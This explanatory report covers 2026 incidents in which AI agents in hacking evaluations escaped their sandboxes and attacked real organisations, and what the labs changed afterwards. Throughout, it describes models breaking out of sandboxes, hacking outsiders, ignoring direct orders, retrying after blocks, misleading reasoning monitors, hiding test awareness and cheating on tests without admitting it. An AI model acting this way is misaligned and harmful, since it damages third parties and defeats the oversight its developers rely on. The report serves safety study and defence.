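| Philadelphia tip | On by design | Submitted a live police form | Yes | 1 | Anthropic, after 72 days | A false tip in a spam folder |

### Dead ends and mistaken targets

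In five of the seven cases, the agents were stuck before they went out of scope. Anthropic admits that it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

Mythos 5's malicious package does not fit this pattern. The model settled on the plan within the first 70 of its nearly 1,900 actions, so it had not run out of other ideas. Haiku 4.5 was not stuck either when it wrote to the Philadelphia police.

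The agents in Irregular's range and in the UK test also mistook outsiders for part of the exercise, or at least wrote in their reasoning that the outsiders were part of it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, so their case is the hardest to explain as a misunderstanding.

The skill involved varied too. In the three cases that Anthropic announced in July, the Claude models got in with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and using pages that needed no login. OpenAI's agents needed several previously unknown flaws, both to get out of their sandbox and to get into Hugging Face. So a model doesn't have to be an exceptional hacker to do damage from a range left online if it comes across an organisation with poor security.

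Only one of the six hacking cases, the research model's, ended because the agent decided to stop, and Anthropic's replays suggest this was partly luck. The other runs ended when the agents lost access, ran out of time or tokens, or had their access cut off.

### How long it took anyone to notice

Detection took between an hour and about seven months, and the delay had little to do with how much harm the agents did. Conspicuous activity got attention quickly. PyPI automatically scans new packages, and UK AISI's agent set off an alarm by using Tor. An early version of Opus 4.6 logged in with a real password and went unnoticed from January to August.

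Outsiders or their software often noticed the incidents before the testers did. Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI knew of it, and PyPI removed the package long before Anthropic knew that Claude had published it. In the UK case, a GitHub user had probably recognised the malware before the institute's alarm went off. But testers can't rely on outsiders to notice, since at least two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing.

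Monitoring built for the test did not detect the agent's actions as they happened in any of the seven cases. The UK alarm came from general security monitoring. Anthropic found its cases only by searching old records after OpenAI's announcement.

The length of a delay also depends on where the count starts. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its account to separate about four and a half days of recorded activity from the two and a half days the agents spent inside its systems. OpenAI's nine-day delay starts at the first break-in at Hugging Face. Counted from late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet against the rules, it is about eight weeks.

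### What the rates mean

In its first search, Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If every run carries this risk, p, and the runs do not affect each other, the chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − p)^n. That chance is about 35% for 10,000 runs and passes 50% at around 16,300. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulated attacks before a release, so even this small risk per run adds up to a substantial chance of an incident over a few rounds of testing.

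In the UK test, 10 of 122 runs went wrong, or about 8%. At that rate, there would be a 57% chance of at least one incident in ten runs. The UK rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two rates measure different things.

Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while UK AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including milder ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to get around request limits. All 122 UK runs had internet access and a difficult target, and more than a third used Mythos 5. Anthropic's total covers every run in which it believed Claude could have got online, whichever Claude model was used and whether or not the model had a reason to try.

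The incident rate can vary greatly depending on which runs are included in the total. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and found seven bad runs, or 1 in 69 million. That rate is of almost no use for judging the danger of a hacking test, because most of those transcripts came from other kinds of work.

The runs were not independent either. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs came from one test and attacked the same company because of the same name clash. If those four count as one event, the chance of an incident in 10,000 runs falls from 35% to about 19%. In the UK test, agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so one bad run made others more likely.

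The assumption of independence fails in the Hugging Face incident. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched took part, which is probably no more than 3.5%. But most joined within hours of each other, after one agent posted that it had found a way in. When runs influence each other like this, a tester may see nothing wrong for a long time and then hundreds of bad runs at once. The formula does not account for this.

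### Would good isolation have been enough?

One view is that these were failures of set-up that properly isolated tests would have prevented. Anthropic still holds a version of this view. Even in its more critical September report, it said its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An outside paper, Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, attributes the UK incident to giving agents internet access and relying on prompts to contain them.

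The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that changed the set-up but used the same model. A firm note about permission stopped Opus 4.7 every time. When the research model could quit without penalty, it always did so soon after finding its target gone. In replays that began later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. Haste may also have contributed to bad set-ups. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that outside testers used to get about five weeks with a model before release and now sometimes get five days.

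In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security technologist Schneier blames the instructions. After reading the UK prompt, Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. This explanation fits the original UK runs fairly well, because the prompt did not cover the open internet. It fits less well with the later replays, in which Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after reading "DO NOT ATTACK", or with OpenAI's agents, which had been told that only one specified flaw would count.

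The opposing view is that the models were at fault, and that isolation only hides this. The UK test is good evidence for this view, because several models worked on the same two ranges and behaved very differently. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten bad runs but only 43 of the 122 total runs. If the model made no difference and the runs were independent, a split at least that lopsided would happen about once in 3,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme, because agents shared accounts and the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly across the models. Even so, the set-up alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

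In a separate UK AISI study, every model tried to cheat on hacking tests at least some of the time, by doing something out of scope or expressly forbidden. Axios reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Most of these attempts presumably never reached an outsider, which is what critics mean when they say isolation hides the problem. The Decoder describes METR's 44 earlier incidents, which came from agents at four developers, so one company's test equipment can't explain them.

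Isolation is a good remedy for the four Irregular cases, where both companies wanted the tests offline. It is a weaker remedy for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI tried to isolate its agents and they got past the barriers. OpenAI now concludes that cutting off direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services that are online. In the UK and Philadelphia tests, the testers wanted a connection, so full isolation would have required a different test.

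The evidence therefore suggests that the first view explains how outsiders were exposed, and the second explains why the agents attacked them. Both institutions that ran tests with Mythos 5 have moved towards accepting this. UK AISI says containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits, and Anthropic says Claude should behave well even when containment fails.

### What this means for ordinary use

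Customers use some of the same models with internet access, so isolation does not protect the public once a model is on sale. The public then relies on other safeguards, many of which the testers had switched off for the tests.

Anthropic checked whether its product safeguards would have stopped its three July incidents. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and two other models triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, mainly because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic gave them only the model's actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each incident, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

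Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews an agent's actions before they happen, performed worse. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, probably because that run looked like a normal hacking exercise. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, though Anthropic saw only simple workarounds.

OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, but the experiments were preliminary and the figure is a best case. A larger number of runs could also offset the reduction. If protections cut Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500 runs by a factor of 100, a million similar runs would still have a 35% chance of causing an incident, the same as 10,000 unprotected runs. Few customers ask a model to break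 into anything, so ordinary sessions are rarely similar to these tests, but there are far more of them.

Safeguards can also fail because someone forgets to turn them on. Xbow, whose AI agents look for security holes in clients' systems with their permission, told Axios that it once forgot to turn on its safeguards in a lab test. Its agent broke into a system, stole credentials and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace and probe its cloud accounts.

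UK AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic considers it unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is probably right for large break-ins but less convincing for smaller violations, because Anthropic's simulated sandbox tests also produced escape attempts during ordinary programming and data work. In the Georgia case, a researcher had only asked Mythos 5 for help with statistics, and a classifier for detecting hacking might well not have flagged a database query.

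## How labs now contain and watch their tests

After the July break-ins, Anthropic stopped outside testers from running hacking tests on its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. The outside tests have since resumed, but only with partners that have committed to a list of safety practices. Anthropic published the list on August 31 and says it follows the practices too. OpenAI halted every run on its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use online tools, then decided case by case which runs could restart, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

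Most of the new rules are ordinary security measures that the developers had not fully applied to tests. Anthropic had started a company-wide security drive in April, and about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The company admits that the drive missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

### Checks before the first run

Anthropic wants testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. Irregular's range stayed connected to the internet from January to July because nobody checked this properly. Some of the routes to the internet did not start from Claude's machine, so a useful check has to cover everything the agent might reach.

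Next, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox by reading its configuration and then trying to escape. The tester instructs the model to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely. The sandbox has no internet connection and ideally sits inside a second sandbox.

A few failed escape attempts are weak evidence that a model can't escape. If the model has a chance p of escaping on each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so even 300 failed attempts are compatible with an escape rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 23,500, the share of bad runs in Anthropic's first search, would take about 70,000 attempts. A model told to escape presumably tries harder than one doing an ordinary test, so fewer attempts would probably be enough. Still, Anthropic has good reason to ask partners to probe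 "at length" before tests with thousands of runs.

A supervised probe can also miss what agents do together. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but its agents then shared their discoveries with each other. One model working alone in a second sandbox would not have had other agents' discoveries to use.

The tester should also confirm that the task has a solution. UK AISI is adding a similar check that tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route. Such checks directly address the dead ends that came before most of the incidents, but they can make the hardest tests less useful. If OpenAI had dropped the ExploitGym tasks that its models had never solved, it would have lost the tasks best able to show that a new model was stronger than the last.

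Labs could also keep such tasks but give the agent a working stop command, which might have ended two of the Claude incidents harmlessly. This is probably one of the easiest safeguards to add, but it is not among the main practices on Anthropic's list.

### Limits in the prompt

Under the new practices, every prompt must state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. Anthropic wants testers to write these as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to avoid claims such as "You do not have internet access".

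When the tester has made a mistake, a false claim gives the model a reason to think that the internet it finds is fake. The instruction applies whether the connection is open or closed, and whether the websites are real or simulated.

Clear limits helped in Anthropic's replays, but with Mythos 5 the effect faded within a few turns, and a hacking run can last well over a thousand turns. Testing software could repeat the limits throughout a run. Anthropic's replays used a single reminder, so they did not test how well repetition would work.

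### Sealing the environment

Anthropic now wants every hacking test to run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model's API, which the testing software uses to call the model. The keys that authorise these calls stay outside the sandbox so that an agent cannot steal them to run more copies of a model. The company has also moved its own riskiest hacking tests to stronger isolation, and its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default.

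According to its technical report, OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside a virtual machine, behind two separate layers of network controls, one for the sandbox and one for the wider cluster. Further controls are meant to stop an agent from changing its own network limits.

If two barriers each fail in one run out of 100, both will fail in one run out of 10,000, but only if their failures are unrelated. OpenAI's barriers did not fail independently in July, because agents could use Artifactory, the shared package server, to get around the company's other network controls.

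OpenAI has removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can reach. High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web content. This exception needs care because agents used a similar service in May to set up their relay on Hugging Face. A service that only returns stored pages would be much safer than one that passes on an agent's requests. OpenAI says it will allow live fetching only for lower-risk research and will decide case by case.

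Engineers keep changing test environments, which can also open gaps in a sealed one. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack the boundaries regularly and find new gaps. UK AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, and its staff will have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

### Watching a run and stopping it

Before July, OpenAI used monitors to read models' chains of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

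OpenAI's new monitoring uses small detectors to check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra models, which OpenAI thinks may have critical hacking ability, it requires the monitoring whenever they use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the model itself.

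OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. It pages safety, security and research staff at any hour if a critical security boundary has likely been breached. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

This rule reverses the default that failed on June 27, when on-call staff let the run continue. It might also have limited the damage on July 19. An alert came at 12:03 that day, but responders only began stopping the runs at 17:37. If they had treated the alert as severe under the new rule, they would have paused the runs by about 12:33, two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

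Agents can still do a lot in half an hour. On July 11, OpenAI's agents needed less time than that to obtain Hugging Face's production credentials and share them on the message board. The rule also relies on people answering the page and being willing to interrupt an expensive run. OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

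In Anthropic's internal hacking tests, a live classifier automatically blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits fast agents, but a false alarm can ruin a run that has lasted a day or more.

False alarms are a particular problem in hacking tests because permitted actions look like attacks. In the incidents that Anthropic replayed, its product classifiers flagged many turns from before the model had reached the internet. The company therefore asks testers to tell their monitor the scope of the exercise, so that it can distinguish attacks on the practice target from attacks on outsiders. OpenAI is also adding tripwires based on deception, usually decoys such as fake credentials. No legitimate task would need these, so an agent touching one is a fairly clear warning sign.

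Another weakness of monitoring a model's reasoning is that the reasoning may not show the model's real motives. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Similarly, when Anthropic put a live classifier into its training environments, it changed the classifier so that models would not be rewarded for evading it.

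### Who can run an unprotected model

Anthropic's practices apply to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the four Claude incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, because one partner had built all the environments involved. Anthropic now treats its partners much like suppliers that have to meet a standard. But it has not said how it checks that they do, so the system seems to rely largely on the partners' own assurances.

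Some outsiders besides testers also have such access. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 by invitation to organisations doing defensive security work, without the classifiers on its public counterpart, Fable 5. On August 31 Anthropic was still writing safety rules for these partners, who already had the model most prone to the summer's failures. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection than the new standard requires.

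The strictest limits apply to a model's weights. Anthropic has cut the number of staff and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights. Its default block on outgoing traffic should also make the weights harder to copy out. OpenAI locked away the weights of the internal model behind the July attack, and now allows models in that family to run only for specific, approved work. These measures guard against theft or a model copying itself, neither of which happened in the summer's incidents.

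Some outside testers are getting deeper access on stricter terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk team in October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must have suitable expertise and be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or taking its funding. Anthropic plans to sort evaluators into three levels by their access and freedom to publish. It has approached Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face.

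#### Restricted models reached through partners

Each partner is also a possible route for unauthorized people to gain access to the model. In the best-known case, a private group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview with a contractor's help. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed where the model was online, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group still had access when Bloomberg first reported the story in April.

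Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. This nearly confirms the access, but no developer appears to have fully confirmed a case of outsiders reaching a restricted model through a partner's account. If the reports are accurate, the method was worryingly simple, and Anthropic was relying partly on nobody guessing an address.

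The model tester METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. The key worked only for models that were already public.

### What the replays found

OpenAI and Anthropic both checked whether their safeguards would have caught the summer's incidents. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face on July 11. That would have left time to prevent the breach, but the alert might have come too late to protect others, since agents had been online since July 8 and took over the application on Modal on July 9.

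OpenAI's other main result was that attacks on infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it tested with its product software and instructions instead of the short, generic prompts it uses for research tests. A separate model that reviews actions needing special permission would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried. The company calls both experiments preliminary.

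The 100-fold drop did not depend on classifiers that block hacking, so a test could perhaps keep the product's instructions about staying within bounds and still measure how well a model attacks its permitted target. OpenAI has not said whether those instructions also lower the model's score, which would make them less useful for testing.

Anthropic says its new live monitors "reliably" caught the behaviour in its incidents, but gives no figures. It also tested an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards. The offline monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions.

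Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss incidents. The same monitor would have caught the research model only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm its actions had caused; the actions alone raised no flag. A monitor probably has to judge each run twice, once with the reasoning and once without. Anthropic says it is making its offline monitoring harder to mislead and has meanwhile added another monitor with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

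Offline monitors can also miss a run because they don't read most of it. According to a commentary by ai.rud.is (2026) on Anthropic's August risk report, one of the company's monitors of internal traffic read every response from common agent software. The monitor that also saw the prompts read 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other traffic involving tools.

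A monitor that reads only a small sample of actions is most likely to miss the suspicious ones when there are few of them. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the malicious package case. If a monitor would flag 1% of those actions, or about 19, but reads only 0.2% of all actions at random, it has about a 4% chance (1 − 0.998^19) of reading at least one of the 19. If half of the actions looked suspicious, the chance would be about 85%. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents.

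### Why hindsight flatters the monitors

The developers built or improved these monitors after they knew what had happened. Anthropic designed its live classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access, the failures it had just read about. OpenAI tuned the monitors for its review of old training records to find the kinds of behaviour seen in July. It is unclear how much of that tuning also went into the system behind its claim about the early alert. Monitors that recognise known kinds of incident may still miss new ones. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, involved no escape or unexpected internet access.

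The replays also provide little evidence about false alarms. A monitor that flagged every run would have caught every incident. Neither company has published how often its live monitor is wrong. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs were bad. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for each bad run. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss them. Anthropic's reviewers had already dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments.

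A recorded agent also cannot react to being caught, whereas Mythos 5 did react when Anthropic let it continue after a block. OpenAI's claim about the early alert matters only if someone would have acted on that alert, and OpenAI staff did receive an alert on June 27.

Outsiders have not filled these gaps. The investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. A better test would be to hide new, harmless attacks in live runs without telling the people on call, then count how many attacks they stop and how many ordinary runs they interrupt. OpenAI plans something similar, using automated probes to check regularly whether its controls work.

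### Which safeguards fit which incidents

| Case | Most likely to have prevented it | Less reliable in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No shared server with internet access | Instructions: agents knew that only one flaw would count |
| Early Opus 4.6 | A check that the range was offline; a working stop command | Monitoring: Anthropic did not replay this case |
| Opus 4.7 | A check that the range was offline; a clear statement of scope | Offline monitoring, which would have come too late |
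| Research model | A check that the range was offline; permission to quit | Monitoring of actions alone |
| Mythos 5's package | A check that the range was offline | Monitoring that trusts the model's reasoning |
| UK AISI test | Limits on outgoing traffic; live monitoring | A direct order, which Mythos 5 ignored in 3 of 25 replays |
| Philadelphia tip | Software that blocks form submissions | Monitoring for attacks |

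Checking the connection would probably have prevented four of the seven cases, at very little cost. The other three needed more expensive changes.

### Isolation against realism

The main argument against sealing every test is still the one UK AISI originally made, that sealed tests are less realistic. For example, an agent that cannot look up a recently published flaw may seem less capable than it is. The size of this effect is unclear because none of the three organisations appears to have published results for the same tasks with and without an internet connection.

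Testers can keep some of the benefit of internet access without an open connection by installing tools in advance, supplying stored web pages or permitting only a few addresses. This works well for tests in which an agent needs to read, but less well for tests of whether it can deceive a person or plant code in a public project. Those tests need a simulated outside world, which models often recognise as a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra did in UK AISI's exercises. Isolation is therefore probably less of a problem for tests of skill than for tests of conduct, where a model's belief that nothing is real can change the result.

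Anthropic allows internet access in tests of unreleased models only after working with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its assigned scope. UK AISI's new rule is looser because it requires a reason for the connection but no proof that the monitoring works. Anthropic's condition seems better for hacking tests, given how much Mythos 5 did in the UK test before anyone noticed.

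### The burden on small testers

All these safeguards take money and staff time. Keeping one person on duty around the clock requires more than four full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours. OpenAI can afford that, but it is a large commitment for a small company like Irregular. Before the first run, a partner that follows Anthropic's full list has to probe the sandbox at length, check every task and set up a live monitor.

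Small testers also have to defend themselves against people. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried to get internal data through a connection point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR treated this attack and the stolen key as near-misses and increased its spending on security. It has also started searching its past tests, and an initial scan found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders. UK AISI's larger search had covered about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, by early August.

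Developers could take over part of this work. They already provide some of the computing. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of API credits investigating the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI supplied credits for free. A developer could also run the live monitor itself, since every call to the model passes through its systems. That would save the tester money, but it would let the developer see the tester's work and end a run, even though the tester is supposed to be independent. Giving testers more time would not have that drawback, and it would help because the new checks make their short deadlines even harder to meet.

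## Whether newer models stay within a test's limits

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the summer. In Anthropic's tests, its latest models leave things outside their sandbox alone far more often than Mythos 5 did. They also suspect more often that someone is testing them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

Results for Mythos 5.1, the first successor to Mythos 5, varied widely between tests. The model never tried to escape in the simulated sandbox tasks that Anthropic built after the incidents. But Anthropic disclosed in its September 1 system card that an outside tester had seen the model use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. The company rated this low severity. In a harder test that Anthropic reported in November, Mythos 5.1 used material from outside its sandbox in 21% of scenarios.

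### A sandbox with a deliberate hole

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs Siren, its test in deliberately weakened sandboxes, on new models before release. In each scenario, something outside the sandbox would help the model finish its job. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the fullest account of the design, reports that Anthropic built more than 1,700 scenarios from 26 sandboxes, which range from light separation between programs to full virtual machines. Each sandbox has a set-up error or a publicly known flaw. These are easy to find because the test is meant to measure whether a model chooses to leave, and harder flaws would also test its skill.

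The bait is an important file, a login or a simulated internet service, and some tasks cannot be finished without it. The prompts tempt the model further by asking it to search thoroughly or by stressing urgency, but they never permit it to leave the sandbox. Anthropic used Claude to write these prompts, and AI judges rejected any that were unrealistic or that authorised an escape. The weak sandbox sits inside a stronger one, so an agent that escapes does not reach real systems.

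Siren measures three things separately: whether the model looked or tried to reach outside, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were only 0.6–1.6%. The rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

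The system card for Mythos 5.2 has higher figures, apparently because they cover any use of the bait. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1% and Mythos 5 in 39%. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios out of 1,800 and could easily be chance, but the drop from Mythos 5 is far too large for that.

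Anthropic cannot fully explain the drop. It had added training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says this does not fully account for Mythos 5.2's result. Clubic reports that the model's use of outside material fell during reinforcement learning.

The results also provide little evidence about hacking tests, where most of the summer's accidents happened, because an agent in a capture-the-flag task is told to break into things and a system administrator has no reason to. Reaching outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios is also still a lot. If a test range has been left connected to the internet by mistake, an agent that only looks around may already be scanning strangers' machines, as Anthropic's research model did.

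Anthropic also tried three protections together: a description of the sandbox and its rules, tools for reporting flaws, and Claude Code's auto mode. IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* reports that misaligned use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. Anthropic had tuned auto mode with Siren, so auto mode would probably do less well on unfamiliar scenarios. Still, the worst model with all three protections did better than the best model without them.

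### When a model suspects a test

Siren's newer models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. According to Clubic, the four newer models did so in 43–67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. In a different test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

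Testers want to know how a model behaves when nobody is checking. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results will look better than its conduct in real work. For example, if a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 runs and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in two of the other four, its overall misbehavior rate would be 2%, while its rate in real work could be close to 50%.

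A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and can suspect a test without changing what it does. The Siren figures give some reason to think that suspicion does not explain most of the improvement. Sonnet 5.5 voiced suspicion most often, in 67% of scenarios. If all its misaligned use came from the other 33%, then even at 1.6%, the top of the reported range, it would have misused the bait in about 5% of those scenarios, far below the 25.8% for Mythos 5 across all scenarios.

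This calculation misses any suspicion that the model did not write down. UK AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so they may also suspect a test without saying so. The technical report behind the institute's post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed among its limitations the chance that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

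Anthropic has also looked for signs in a model's internal activity that it suspects a test. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the sense of being tested had influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. This is a fair criticism, because a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test would get the same score as one that becomes more reckless.

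A model that believes it is being tested may behave worse or better than it would in real use. Mythos 5 attacked a real developer while insisting that the target was simulated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising, and its experiments suggest that the effect depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. A model that thinks it is in a hacking game with fake opponents may see no reason to hold back, while one that thinks its conduct is being graded may behave better than usual. The newest Claude models tend to suspect that their conduct is being graded, so their good test results are more likely to overstate how well they behave in real use than to understate it.

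OpenAI's study also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. The ranking of Mythos 5.2 above Mythos 5 is therefore more trustworthy than the 3.1% figure. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes the new model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict, but still rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

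OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because of its results in alignment tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, published on September 28. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

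Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April mainly because it was so good at hacking. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because of how it behaved, which is stronger evidence that alignment tests can change a commercial decision. But neither shelving a model nor limiting its release prevents accidents during training and testing.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its system cards describe tests of whether agents get around explicit refusals, attack infrastructure outside their task, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. These tests cover much of what went wrong in July. To find failures it has not thought of, OpenAI also uses auditor agents that vary the tasks and environments and look for ways to make a model misbehave. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, trying to cross sandbox boundaries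 to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI does not name the models, so these findings cannot be attributed to GPT-6.2 Astra.

The AI security company Gray Swan has compared how often recent models cheat to raise their scores. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, the lowest of the models compared, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates measure cheating rather than attacks on outsiders, though the Hugging Face break-in grew out of an effort to cheat. The comparison suggests that any progress at OpenAI and Anthropic has not spread to the whole industry.

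If a developer revises a model until it passes, the final version may behave better, or it may only be better at recognising the tests. This is a general risk, not a finding about GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is a reason to keep some tests out of the process of choosing and improving a model.

### The range that was supposed to last

A model's willingness to stay inside a sandbox matters more if the model could break out. That possibility became more of a concern on December 1, when UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both taken control of the most sensitive part of Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range.

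Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does confidential research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that UK AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders did not plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that building it took five months and that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

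GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, failed every time. A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

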